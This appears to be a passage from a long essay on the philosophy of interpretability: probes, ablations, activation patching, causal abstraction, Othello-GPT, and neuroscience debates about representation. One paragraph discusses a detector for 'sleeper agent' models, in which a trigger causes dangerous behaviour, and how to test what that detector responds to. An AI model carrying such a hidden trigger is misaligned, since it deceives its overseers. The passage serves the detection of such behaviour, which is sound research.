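Researchers who probe artificial networks usually compare the probe's output with the true labels. To match the behavioural studies, they would compare it with the network's own answers, especially the wrong ones. In networks, as Kriegeskorte and Douglas note of brains, decoding a stimulus reverses the direction of processing, while decoding a response follows it.

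Suppose the invented language model with a plural state in its middle layer chooses the right verb in 950 of 1,000 sentences, and a probe on that layer correctly classifies the subject as singular or plural in 950. The model's verb must then match the probe's output in at least 900 sentences, and would match in about 905 if their mistakes were unrelated. High overall agreement is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the information the probe decodes.

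The 50 sentences with the wrong verb are more informative. If the probe still gives the subject's true number for nearly all of them, the layer resembles retinotopic cortex in the study by Williams, Dang and Kanwisher, where the information was present but the answer did not follow it. If the probe performs at chance, the layer resembles LOC. If the probe is usually wrong, the layer already encoded the mistake, as the late MEG patterns did when people confused two positions.

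It is better to train the probe on the true labels of sentences that the model gets right, as Robinson and colleagues did with their correct trials, and then look at the sentences the model gets wrong. If the probe is instead trained to predict the model's answers, its success is harder to interpret. The sentence determines which verb the model gives the higher probability, so a powerful enough probe could work out the answer from any layer that preserves the sentence. In the last layer, even a linear probe will succeed, because the model scores "is" and "are" with weighted sums of that layer's output.

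A standard language model has no direct counterpart to response time, because it does the same number of processing steps for each word it predicts. Researchers could instead use the model's confidence, measured by how much more probability it assigns to one verb than the other, and test whether confidence rises with distance from the probe's boundary.

Researchers can also label a model's internal states by its performance, for example by whether transplanting a state from its step-by-step reasoning leads to the right answer. If a probe can predict these labels from the states, and not just by detecting how far the reasoning had progressed, then the states contain information about whether the model will succeed.

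Such a result would not show what that something is. The labels record whether the model succeeded, not which answer it gave, so a successful state might contain the answer, an intermediate step, or only a sign that the problem was easy. Transplanting a whole state also cannot show that the model relied on the direction the probe found, because the rest of the state is transplanted too.

A probe may also predict behaviour only because it detects a feature of the input that is correlated with that behaviour. The detector that MacDiarmid and others built for "sleeper agents" separated prompts with a trigger from prompts without one almost perfectly. If the trigger nearly always causes the dangerous behaviour, the detector will predict the behaviour equally well whether it responds to the trigger or to what the model is about to do. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing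 the detector on prompts where the trigger appears but the model behaves safely, or where the model behaves dangerously without the trigger.

Unlike neuroscientists, researchers who study neural networks can record every layer, so they can test whether a probe on one layer still predicts the model's mistakes after they control for another layer. But a language model often carries the same information through many layers. If it represents a singular subject as plural by layer 10, probes on layers 10 to 20 may all classify the subject as plural, even if the verb depends on only one of those layers. To find out which one, researchers have to change the information in one layer while preventing the other layers from passing it on.

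## Intervening on the decoded state

Suppose a researcher deletes the information about grammatical number from one layer of the language model, and the model still chooses the right verb. The model apparently did not need that layer's information, even if a probe could read it well. If the model starts to choose wrongly, it probably did use the information. Experiments like this are the most direct test of Level 3 claims, which are about representations as used. They are much easier to run on artificial networks than on brains because researchers can set any activation in a network to any value, but it is still hard to delete one piece of information and nothing else.

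### A definition of use

Harding turns this idea into a definition. A system uses the information its activations carry about a property *Z* if its performance gets worse when someone lowers that information and leaves the activations otherwise unchanged. Whether a change lowers the information depends on how the downstream system decodes *Z*, so Harding uses the class of probes that are plausible proxies for that system, *G*.

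For a given activation vector *h*, a probe *g* in this class gives each label of *Z* a probability. The entropy *H* of these probabilities is high when the probe is undecided and zero when it is certain. An intervention *a* replaces *h* with a new vector *a*(*h*). It meets the *ablate condition* if

*H*(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > *H*(*g*(*h*)) for every successful probe *g* in *G*

Every plausible readout must become less certain about *Z*. If even one stayed certain, the later layers might be using it, and unchanged performance would not show whether the network uses *Z*. The condition concerns the probe's certainty rather than its accuracy because a network can use incorrect information.

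The *control condition* covers the demand that everything else stay the same. For every other property *Y*, and every successful probe *g*_Y that could stand in for the way the downstream system decodes *Y*,

KL(*g*_Y(*h*) ‖ *g*_Y(*a*(*h*))) ≈ 0

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, so the intervention must leave the predictions about *Y* almost unchanged. In Harding's example, BERT fills the blank in "The man with the children ___ at us" and gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If an intervention removes the information about number and BERT then gives the two verbs equal probability, BERT seems to have used that information. But if the intervention also scrambled the information about which words depend on which, BERT may instead have become unable to identify the subject.

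No experiment can fully meet either condition, because there are too many probes and properties to test. Harding suggests training several probes for each property and treating them as a sample. For the control condition, researchers can check the properties that appear in rival explanations, keep the change to the activations small, and compare its side effects with those of a random change of the same size. If two properties are inseparable, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

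Even a good intervention can give misleading results if many layers follow it. A backup mechanism may compensate for the loss and hide its effect. The altered vector may also be so unlike anything the network normally produces that the network's behaviour breaks down for reasons unrelated to *Z*.

### A layer with two copies

A very small network shows how the choice of intervention affects the conclusion. Its layer holds two values, *h* = (*z*, *z*), where *z* is 1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular. The output depends only on the first value, and is "are" when that value is positive and "is" when it is negative. A probe can perfectly read whether the subject is plural from either value.

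| Intervention | New state | Can a probe still read *z*? | Choice of verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the second number to zero | (*z*, 0) | Yes, from the first | Always right |
| Set the first number to zero | (0, *z*) | Yes, from the second | At chance |
| Remove the direction (1, 1) | (0, 0) | No | At chance |

The first intervention fails the ablate condition, because a probe on the first coordinate predicts number with the same confidence as before. The intervention leaves performance unchanged, but this does not show that the network does not use information about number. Removing the direction (1, 1) meets the condition and destroys performance, which shows that the network uses the layer's information about number.

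However, this intervention also removed the second number, which never affected the output. Harding's definition can be used to determine whether a network uses the information in a layer, but not which part of the layer it uses. A linear probe would not help to find that part. If its training penalises large weights, as is common, the probe will weight the two numbers equally and point along (1, 1), whereas the network uses only the first number, which corresponds to the direction (1, 0).

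A second network adds the two numbers and responds to the sign of the sum. Setting the second number to zero leaves the sum with the right sign, so this network also continues to choose correctly, even though it uses that number. An intervention without effect can therefore mean either that the system doesn't use the state or that it uses the state but can work without it. To tell the two networks apart, a researcher could replace the second number with its value from a sentence of the opposite kind, giving (*z*, −*z*). This would not affect the first network, but it would reduce the second network's sum to zero. Replacing activations from one input with those from another is called *activation patching*.

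### Iterative null-space projection

In a real network nobody knows in advance which directions carry the information. *Iterative null-space projection*, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced, finds them with probes. The researcher trains a linear probe for the property and removes from every activation vector the part that the probe reads. For a probe with a single row of weights *w*, the new vector is

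*h*′ = *h* − [(*w* · *h*) / (*w* · *w*)] *w*

The probe's weighted sum is now zero for every input. The researcher trains a new probe on the altered vectors, removes the component that probe uses, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing.

The small network shows why one round may not be enough. Suppose the first probe has the weights (2, 1), which also read *z* perfectly. Removing this direction turns (*z*, *z*) into (−0.2*z*, 0.4*z*). That probe can no longer read *z*, but a new one can. The first number has also changed sign, so the network would choose the wrong verb every time. The researcher would have caused these errors by reversing the information, not by removing it. A second round reduces the state to (0, 0).

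Harding criticizes the method for using only linear probes, which means it meets the ablate condition only if every plausible readout is linear. Ravfogel and colleagues themselves found that a nonlinear probe could still recover the property after the intervention, so unchanged performance would not show that the network ignores the property.

The method can also violate the control condition, because the directions for different properties may overlap. Suppose one probe reads number along (1, 0) and another reads tense along (0.6, 0.8), with a positive score meaning "past". For the vector (1, −0.5), the tense score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the tense probe outputs "past". Removing the number direction leaves (0, −0.5), whose tense score is −0.4, so the output changes to "present". Harding notes that some overlap is inevitable if there are more properties than dimensions. The projection is also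 stronger than the ablate condition requires, since it makes the probes completely uncertain rather than just less certain.

A drop in performance after the projection may thus be due to the loss of some other property. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared it with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. If removing random directions does much less damage, the chosen directions matter more than most. This doesn't show that they matter because of the property the researcher had in mind, but Harding considers the method useful as a coarse test.

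### Changing the board in Othello

Deleting information from a network can only make it perform worse, which many other kinds of damage would also do. Replacing the information with a specific alternative allows a more demanding prediction about what the network will do. The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. The discs already on the board determine which moves are legal.

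In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. It received no picture of the board and no rules, but it learned to produce moves that were nearly always legal. The researchers trained nonlinear probes to decode the state of each square from the model's activations. They then adjusted the activations until the probes' output showed a board that differed from the real one in one square. Since the altered board had different legal moves, the researchers checked whether the model's predictions now fitted that board or the real one.

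The predictions changed to fit the altered board, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this to confirm that the encoded board has a causal role. That seems right, because random damage to the activations might produce illegal moves but would be very unlikely to produce the moves that are legal on one particular alternative board. But the editing method made it hard to say what in the activations had changed, because it repeatedly adjusted them in whatever direction moved a nonlinear probe towards the desired answer.

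Nanda and colleagues simplified the test in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black", "white" or "empty". With these labels, linear probes succeeded. To change a square, they added a multiple of the relevant probe direction to the activations at each layer, and the model's moves again changed to match. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a version that intervenes at only one layer.

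The choice of labels matters because a black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's. To read colour from a code for "mine" and "yours", a probe has to combine the code with whose turn it is. A linear probe cannot do this, just as it could not combine the two signs in the earlier example. The board was in the activations, but it looked nonlinear when labelled by colour, which seemed natural to people watching the game. The success of the simpler intervention is also a reason to prefer describing the model as encoding "mine" and "yours" rather than colour.

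*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents Othello-GPT as a compelling case of a model that tracks a changing state of affairs. The case is compelling partly because every legal move depends on the board, so researchers can calculate exactly what should follow from any change to it, which is rarely possible for properties of ordinary sentences.

### Decodable but inert, causal but hard to decode

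Researchers often need to intervene on a network because the layers where a probe works best may not be the ones the network relies on. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, describe a network in which a probe works well at some layers the network relies on little, and poorly at some layers it does rely on. They trained a 12-layer *vision transformer* to count up to ten black shapes in an image, and it counted perfectly on both training and test images. This type of network divides the image into square patches and keeps an activation vector, or token, for each. It also has a classification token, which gathers information from the patches and supplies the final answer.

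The researchers used pairs of images, such as one with objects A and B and a copy without B. They ran the network on both and transplanted tokens from one run to the other, one layer at a time. In the early layers, moving the token for B into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, as expected if these layers simply register what is in each patch.

In the middle layers, moving object A's token from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer to 2, and the reverse transplant changed it to 1. Object A is in both images, so transplanting its token should have made no difference if the token only registered A's presence. The token evidently also carried information about the rest of the image. In the final layers, transplanting object tokens had no effect, and only transplanting the classification token could change the answer.

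The accuracy of linear probes did not match these causal effects. A probe on a single object token could not reliably read the total in the middle layers, where the token affected the answer, but was over 90 per cent accurate in the final layers, where the token had no effect. Probe accuracy on the classification token passed 90 per cent in the middle layers, but that token had no causal effect until the end.

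| Token and layers | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does transplanting the token change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object, middle | Weakly | Yes |
| Object, final | Yes, over 90% | No |
| Classification, middle | Yes, about 90% | No |
| Classification, final | Yes | Yes |

The inert object tokens are a clear counterexample to the decoder's dictum. A researcher with only the probe results would probably have picked them as the place where the network represents number. The architecture helps explain why they are inert. In a standard vision transformer, the classifier reads only the classification token after the last layer, so the object tokens can no longer affect the output at that point.

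In the middle layers, when Huang and Chang moved one object's token from a three-object run into a one-object run, the answer rose to 2 but never to 3. This fits the probe result that the token contains only a rough trace of the total. But the probe may have missed some of the information in the token. It was trained on about 750 object tokens, one per image, each with 768 elements. More images or a nonlinear probe might have revealed more.

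The classification token in the middle layers resembles the second number in the small networks, where a lack of effect could mean either that the network didn't use the state or that it could do without it. Huang and Chang suggest that the patches are still writing information into this token, so later layers overwrite the transplanted state. In an ordinary run, the count already in the token might still contribute to the answer. They call their account of how the count moves through the network preliminary, though the mismatch held across 20 pairs of images.

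### Three strengths of claim about a robot

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) separates three claims that researchers often conflate. It studies progress in π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images, the arm's position and a written instruction. It measures progress as the fraction of the task's duration remaining.

A property is *weakly decodable* if a linear probe can read it from new examples of the same kind as the training examples. Such a probe can rely on a shortcut. If a red mug is the target in every training example, a probe for the target's height may only be tracking the red mug. The property is *strongly decodable* if the same probe, without retraining, still works when researchers change the inputs that the property depends on, for instance by replacing the instruction with "pick up the blue bowl". It is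 *steerable* if changing the activations along the probe's direction makes the model act as though the property had changed.

To steer, one wants to raise the probe's reading by some amount Δ. If the probe has weights *w*, the new activation vector is

*h*′ = *h* + (Δ / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

The probe's reading rises by exactly Δ, because *w* · *w* = ‖*w*‖². The test is whether the model then behaves as it would on inputs with the new value.

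Progress was weakly decodable from the first layer of the model's language component, where a linear probe explained 95 per cent of its variation. The researchers then changed the noun in the instruction, for example from "pear" to "apple", but kept the same recording of the robot moving the pear. The robot was no longer making progress on the instructed task, but the probe's output hardly changed. The probe had apparently learned to estimate progress from the images without using the instruction.

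Bhardwaj and colleagues trained another probe on layer 10, this time including examples with altered instructions, labelled as having made no progress. This probe did respond to the change of noun, though it explained only 33 per cent of the variation in ordinary cases. By their own definition, the evidence for their conclusion that progress is strongly decodable is rather weak, because the probe had been trained on the kind of change that was supposed to test it.

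The researchers tried steering by shifting the activations in the first layer as though the robot were 20 per cent further through its task. But probes on all the later layers still decoded the original value, and the robot's actions did not come to resemble those from the later stage of a demonstration.

This is good evidence that the model does not read progress along that direction in that layer, but weaker evidence that it does not use progress at all. The direction came from a first-layer probe of the kind whose predictions did not depend on the instruction, and later layers may recompute progress from the images, which the intervention did not change. Like the probe along (1, 1) in the small network, this probe may also have found a different direction from the one the model uses.

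The probe was still useful for detecting unfamiliar situations. When the robot enters one and stops making progress, the probe's estimate stalls, and an alarm based on this did about as well as existing detection methods. The alarm only requires the estimate to track what is happening, whether or not the model uses that estimate.

### Waking an idle pathway

Failed interventions can hide a real use of information, and successful ones can create a use that was not there before. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with patching that transplants only one direction of an activation vector. If *h*_A and *h*_B are the activations for two inputs and *v* is a direction of length 1, patching from A into B gives

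*h*_B + (*v* · *h*_A − *v* · *h*_B) *v*

They construct a network with three hidden units that simply copies its input *x* to its output:

*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*), output = 0·*h*₁ + 2·*h*₂ + 1·*h*₃ = *x*

The input affects the output only through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but is not connected to the output, and the second is connected to the output but always has a value of zero.

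Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the input 5. A researcher would naturally conclude that this direction carries the input to the output, though neither unit contributes to the output in a normal run. The two inputs produce different activations in the disconnected unit, and the patch adds half of that difference to the dormant unit, which then changes the output.

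Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after words like "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier traced how the model passes on information about which name comes first, and found that one component, a block of 3,072 hidden units in layer 8, contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues searched this block for a direction that would make the model favour the wrong name when patched. They used *distributed alignment search*, which adjusts a direction step by step until patching it has the desired effect.

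They measured success by how far the patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, with 100 per cent meaning no preference either way. Patching the direction they found reduced the preference by 46.7 per cent. But the block outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions cannot affect anything later. When they removed the part of the direction that lay in those disconnected dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. Patching the entire block slightly increased the preference for the correct name.

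By contrast, patching a direction in the model's *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output, reduced the preference by 140.7 per cent. The reduction was 127.5 per cent without the part of the direction that the relevant later components could not read. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because all the information at that position has to pass through it, and checking any direction by other means.

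Fact editing has the same problem. Researchers can change the weights of a single layer so that a model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such edits often work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that these edits are closely related to patching one direction and may work by activating a dormant pathway, so a successful edit is not evidence that the layer stored the original fact.

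Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the same test, removing the disconnected part, to the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries the input to the output. Patching from 5 into 1 then gives an output of only 1.8, so by this test the third unit would count as an illusion too.

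Their result depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. By the same calculation, the supposedly illusory direction then gives 2.6, so it does better than the genuine one. Stretching the remaining part back to a length of 1 makes both directions give 5. Either way, the test cannot identify the right direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the axes makes the illusory direction look like the genuine one.

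The dispute about GPT-2 is partly about what counts as success. The patch in layer 8 made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2 per cent of the time, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that a single component rarely determines a prediction, but that three components with this effect together would. Their best argument, which doesn't rely on either measure, is that they could find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. The existence of such a direction is therefore little evidence of what the block has learned.

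### When any algorithm fits any network

Researchers use *causal abstraction* to test a whole hypothesis about how a network solves a task. They write the hypothesis as a simple algorithm with intermediate variables, then look for parts of the network that correspond to those variables. The correspondence holds if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as patching the matching part of the network. They score the correspondence by the percentage of patches for which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

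A variable may be spread over many units, so researchers first apply an *alignment map*, a reversible function that expresses the activations in new coordinates. They replace some of these coordinates with their values from another input, convert the result back to ordinary activations and run the rest of the network. The map is usually linear, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps.

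Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. The proof's assumptions are fairly mild, the most important being that different inputs always produce different activations and that, at every layer, each possible output can be produced by some activation vector. A flexible enough map can then identify the two inputs involved in a patch, compute what the algorithm would output, and supply activations that lead to that output, leaving the network to carry out only the last step.

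The experiments go further than the proof, because the method also succeeded on networks that could not solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm had one variable, the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm matched models with random weights 100 per cent of the time. In the largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

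Such maps are not always easy to find. In a task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, one of three algorithms stayed at around 50 per cent even with a nonlinear map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map being too small. Their map for the sentence task also scored low on names that were not in its training data. A map that has only memorised how to produce the right answers for certain names should fail this test, so testing on new kinds of input is as important for interventions as it is for probes.

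The same dispute arose over complex probes. A powerful alignment map can make almost any layer appear to use a property of the input, just as a powerful probe can find almost any property in almost any layer. Linear maps separated trained from untrained models much better. Their scores on the sentence task rose with the model's performance and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps.

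In a follow-up, *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) give a reason not to rely on linearity alone. They imagine adding one neuron to an English language model. The neuron registers whether the subject is a man or a woman, but it has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves as before. The model already has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the neuron and this direction into a single coordinate, and patching that coordinate makes the subject's gender appear to control the number of the verb.

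Suppose the activation along the number direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and the inert neuron's activation is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman". "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −2), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (−1, 2). Replacing the first sentence's component along (1, 1)/√2 with the second's gives (1, 0). The activation along the number direction is now positive, so the model continues with "are", though both subjects are singular and the model never used the neuron.

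Makelov's example relied on a direction that is normally dormant. Here the model constantly uses the direction that changes the output, so checking for dormant directions would not expose the error. Sutter and colleagues report such "parasite features" in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a feature must pass the intervention test to be a faithful account of the model, but that passing is not enough. Barez and colleagues similarly advise treating steering as evidence of causal influence but not, on its own, as an explanation of the mechanism.

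For the invented plural state, a patch that changes "is" to "are" is therefore only initial evidence. The researcher should also check that the patched activations resemble ones the model produces normally, that the effect carries over to new nouns and constructions, and that earlier layers write the subject's number along the patched direction. Makelov and colleagues made the last check for their direction in the residual stream and found that the components already known to send the information about name order write to it.

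### Stimulating face-selective cortex

Neuroscientists can intervene too, but much less precisely. Some patients have electrodes in their temporal lobes for clinical reasons, and researchers can pass a current through sites that respond more to faces than to other things. In *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, patients looked at a person's face while the researchers either stimulated a site or pretended to. The patients then said whether the face had stayed the same or become distorted.

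The researchers stimulated 52 sites in the fusiform area, on the underside of the temporal lobe, and 24 of them were face-selective. Patients reported distortions only at some of the face-selective sites, and only when the current was real, not in sham trials. The sham trials make it unlikely that patients were just saying what they thought the researchers expected. Still, the researchers call the reports anecdotal, because limited equipment and time in the clinic prevented a properly controlled experiment.

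A distorted face is more informative than a general failure to see, since it suggests that the current disturbed something involved in seeing faces. But the patients were looking at faces, and to meet anything like Harding's control condition, the researchers would need to show that other objects looked the same during stimulation. The result also doesn't show what information about faces the current disturbed. Decoding might show that activity at a site differs depending on whose face the patient sees, but passing current through the site does not replace one person's identity with another's, whereas the Othello experiment changed a particular square on the board.

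Stimulation had no effect at some face-selective sites, a result as ambiguous as the one for the second number in the small networks. The brain may not use the activity at these sites for seeing faces, other sites may compensate, or the current may have been too weak.

Electrical stimulation can also affect regions far from the electrode. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* describes a patient with electrodes in several face-selective regions. Stimulating any one of four regions made distant regions, including some in the other hemisphere, less selective for faces. The effect ran in both directions between the back and front of the temporal lobe. If a face looks distorted during stimulation, the cause may therefore lie in a region far from the electrode. In an artificial network, researchers can check for this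 by holding the other activations at their original values while they change one. The researchers in this study could record activity in the distant regions but could not hold it constant.

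## Error, and whether causal use is enough

When a driver presses the brake pedal of an older car, the pressure in the brake line rises and the pads slow the wheels. The pressure would pass a decoding test, because it carries information about how hard the driver is pressing. It would also pass an intervention test, because a mechanic who raised it with a pump would stop the car. But we can explain how the brakes work by saying that the pedal moves the fluid, which moves the pads, without saying that the fluid *represents* the pedal.

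Some philosophers think that much of the evidence for representation in brains shows only that a state is a link in a causal chain. If they are right, even a perfect intervention shows no more than that. One response is to look for error as well, since a representation, unlike a mere causal link, can be wrong about something.

### Four relations and a causal mediator

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence that neuroscientists give for representation into four kinds. Their example is a person who sees an apple and decides whether to eat it. Let *s* be the apple's ripeness, *r* a neural response and *n* another feature, such as colour. The response is *sensitive* to ripeness if one could infer ripeness from it. It is *specific* to ripeness if ripeness explains most of its variation. It is *invariant*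 to colour if colour makes no difference to it among equally ripe apples. Each of these relations has a measure that runs from 0 to 1:

sensitivity = *I*(*s*;*r*) / *H*(*s*)

specificity = *I*(*s*;*r*) / *H*(*r*)

invariance = 1 − *I*(*n*;*r*|*s*) / *H*(*r*|*s*)

Here *H* is entropy, *I* is mutual information, and the bar means "given". Decoders mainly measure sensitivity, because they infer the stimulus from the response. Models that predict the response from the stimulus mainly measure specificity.

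The measures can expose a confound. Suppose half the apples are ripe, 90 per cent of the ripe ones are red, and 90 per cent of the unripe ones are green. A response that depends only on colour has a sensitivity to ripeness of 0.53, which seems reasonably high. But its invariance to colour is 0, and among apples of the same colour it carries no information about ripeness, which a researcher would miss without measuring colour.

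The fourth relation is *functionality*. A response is functional if later processes get their information about ripeness from it. Pohl and colleagues argue that correlations cannot establish this, because some unrecorded activity might cause both the response and the behaviour, so they regard interventions as the gold standard. One of their examples is a 1990 experiment in which Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated neurons in area MT that respond most strongly to a particular direction of motion. The monkeys then reported seeing motion in that direction more often.

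John Krakauer and William Ramsey reply in *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation* that what researchers commonly present as evidence for neural representations is not evidence for them at all. Sprevak and Fallon summarise the argument in *Intro to the Symposium*, which opens a special issue on representation. Krakauer and Ramsey hold that one can explain and predict just as much by calling the neural state a "causal mediator", something that passes on an effect without representing its cause. They want a higher standard of evidence, which might depend on how higher-level computations "consume" the state. They accept that people have cognitive representations and doubt only that researchers have shown neural states to play this role.

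The brake line supports their main point. Its pressure is sensitive and specific to the force on the pedal, invariant to which foot the driver uses, and functional. A state can therefore do well on all four counts and still be only a causal mediator. Pohl and colleagues could answer that they set out to organise evidence, not to define representation. But they also want their framework to help determine when the evidence for representation is strong, so it matters that a brake line scores so well.

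### The job description challenge

Krakauer and Ramsey's argument builds on the *job description challenge* from Ramsey's 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*. According to this challenge, anyone who calls a state a representation must explain why its job is to represent something, and not just to respond to one thing and cause another. Ramsey thought many of the sensory states that neuroscientists call representations fail the challenge because they are merely detectors. The bending strip in a thermostat, which Dretske counts as a representation, looks much like a detector too.

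One reply is that the word "represents" is useful to scientists. A neuron in the fusiform area responds to a face only because light reaches the retina and signals pass through several earlier stages. Neuroscientists usually ignore those stages and relate the neuron directly to the face. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) argues that without the word, they would have no convenient way to justify this focus on distant causes. That may explain why the word is popular, but it does not meet the challenge. People also say that a car stopped because the driver pressed the brake pedal, ignoring the brake fluid, and they don't need to call the fluid a representation to do so.

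Zina Ward addresses the challenge for commands, such as signals for muscles to move. Commands don't describe the world, so she asks what distinguishes them from triggers that simply make something happen. According to Sprevak and Fallon, she answers that a command can be separated, in a certain sense, from any one behaviour. The same idea seems useful for states that do describe the world. The pressure in a brake line has one effect, but a rat that has learned where the food is may approach the place when hungry, ignore it when full, and take a new route when the old one is blocked.

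Structural theories give another answer. *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* (Lee and Calder, 2023) presents structural representation as a response to doubts about whether the states cognitive scientists call representations do anything recognisably representational. People use maps to find their way, and an animal could use the relations among a set of its brain states in a similar way.

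Shea's toy robot illustrates what evidence about consumption might look like. Its wheels turn at a speed set by δ = *t* − *r*, where *t* registers the charger's position and *r* registers the robot's own. *r* is a cause of the wheel speed, but that alone doesn't explain why subtracting *r* from *t* gets the robot to the charger from any starting point. The subtraction works because both registers track positions on the same scale, so the way the robot combines its states makes sense given what they are about.

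The experiments on Othello-GPT provide evidence of this kind for a real network. Editing one square of the encoded board changed the model's moves to match. In Othello, whether a disc makes a move legal depends on the discs around it, so the same edit should have different effects in different positions. A causal mediator account could list all these effects one by one, but a researcher who knows the rules and knows that the activations encode a board can predict them in positions nobody has tested.

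This seems to be the best answer to Krakauer and Ramsey. Every representation is also a physical state with causes and effects, so a purely causal description is always available. The question is whether describing the state by its content lets researchers predict more than they could from the causal links they have already measured. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) similarly argue that questions about computation and representation are best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction.

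By this standard, Salzman's experiment is weaker evidence than the Othello experiments, because the stimulation would have had the same effect if MT activity simply pushed the decision one way or the other, as the brake fluid pushes the pads. But Krakauer and Ramsey may overstate their disagreement with Pohl and colleagues, who also say that fully understanding functionality requires models of several stages, from sensory input to action. Pohl and colleagues cite work by Wilming and colleagues that followed a perceptual decision from early visual areas, through parietal and motor areas that accumulated the evidence and turned it into a plan, to the response. That work is evidence about consumption, and researchers could strengthen it by testing whether the same sensory state guides different actions when the task changes.

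### Inferring representations from behaviour

The four relations all begin with a recorded neural response. Aizawa, in *Evidence for Representation*, points out that scientists can also begin with behaviour and infer a representation because it would explain what they see, which is called *abduction*. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman inferred from the way rats ran through mazes that they had "cognitive maps". O'Keefe and Dostrovsky did not report the hippocampal cells now called place cells until 1971.

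The behaviourist B. F. Skinner objected that such inferences are too easy. If psychologists can attribute to the mind whatever ideas would produce the behaviour, the ideas explain nothing. In reply, Aizawa argues that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley relied on abduction in the work on the nerve impulse that won them a Nobel Prize. Scientists who admire that work can't dismiss abduction merely because it concerns things nobody has observed.

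Aizawa's argument succeeds against a blanket ban on inferring unobserved states, but it is weaker against Krakauer and Ramsey. He distinguishes abduction from inference to the best explanation because abduction does not tell anyone how to choose between rival explanations, so it does not settle whether a neural state is a representation or just a causal mediator. Krakauer and Ramsey believe in cognitive representations, so they can also accept Tolman's map and still ask whether the place cells are that map. Aizawa says that scientists "coordinate" the behavioural evidence with single-cell recordings, but admits that nobody has a theory of how this works.

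According to Sprevak and Fallon, Daniel Burnston and Tomás Ryan take talk of neural representation as a commitment to "latent structures" that govern how the whole organism responds. Burnston and Ryan reject the idea that representation is basically single neurons encoding information in their spikes. A latent structure could take many physical forms, so how single neurons respond may hardly matter.

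Memory shows why this is attractive. Someone who isn't thinking about her childhood address still knows it, and if the brain stores the address in the strengths of connections between neurons, a decoder trained on current activity might find no trace of it. Likewise, the weights that make an artificial network continue "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" are still there while it processes a recipe, even though no probe on its activations would find Warsaw then. A theory based only on responses to stimuli would miss these cases.

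However, a latent structure that governs behaviour might itself be a causal mediator, so the job description challenge applies to it too. Latent structures are also hard to identify. Mace observes in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* that researchers often define the vehicles of neural representation loosely, as neurons, spikes, chemical processes or other patterns. Burnston and Ryan give a good reason to widen the search for vehicles, but no test for whether researchers have found one.

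Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, would rather not impose a strict test yet. Since nobody knows which properties of the brain explain cognition, they think scientists should be free to use the word "representation" liberally. That is sensible advice for choosing what to study, but it is less helpful once a researcher claims that a brain or a network has made a mistake, because the claim implies that some state had false content.

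### An electrical outlet that looks like a face

Pohl and colleagues mention error when they discuss sensitivity. Someone who can barely tell trees apart may represent an oak as a beech, so her representation has a low sensitivity to beeches. They add that it may still be more sensitive to being a beech than to any other feature. But we can't identify mistakes in general by assuming that a state represents whatever it is most sensitive to, because the strongest correlate of a state is often a disjunction or something close to the state itself, as Shea's examples showed.

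A malfunction counts as misrepresentation only if it is a failure to match some condition in the world. A blocked artery fails to do its job, for example, but it isn't wrong about anything.

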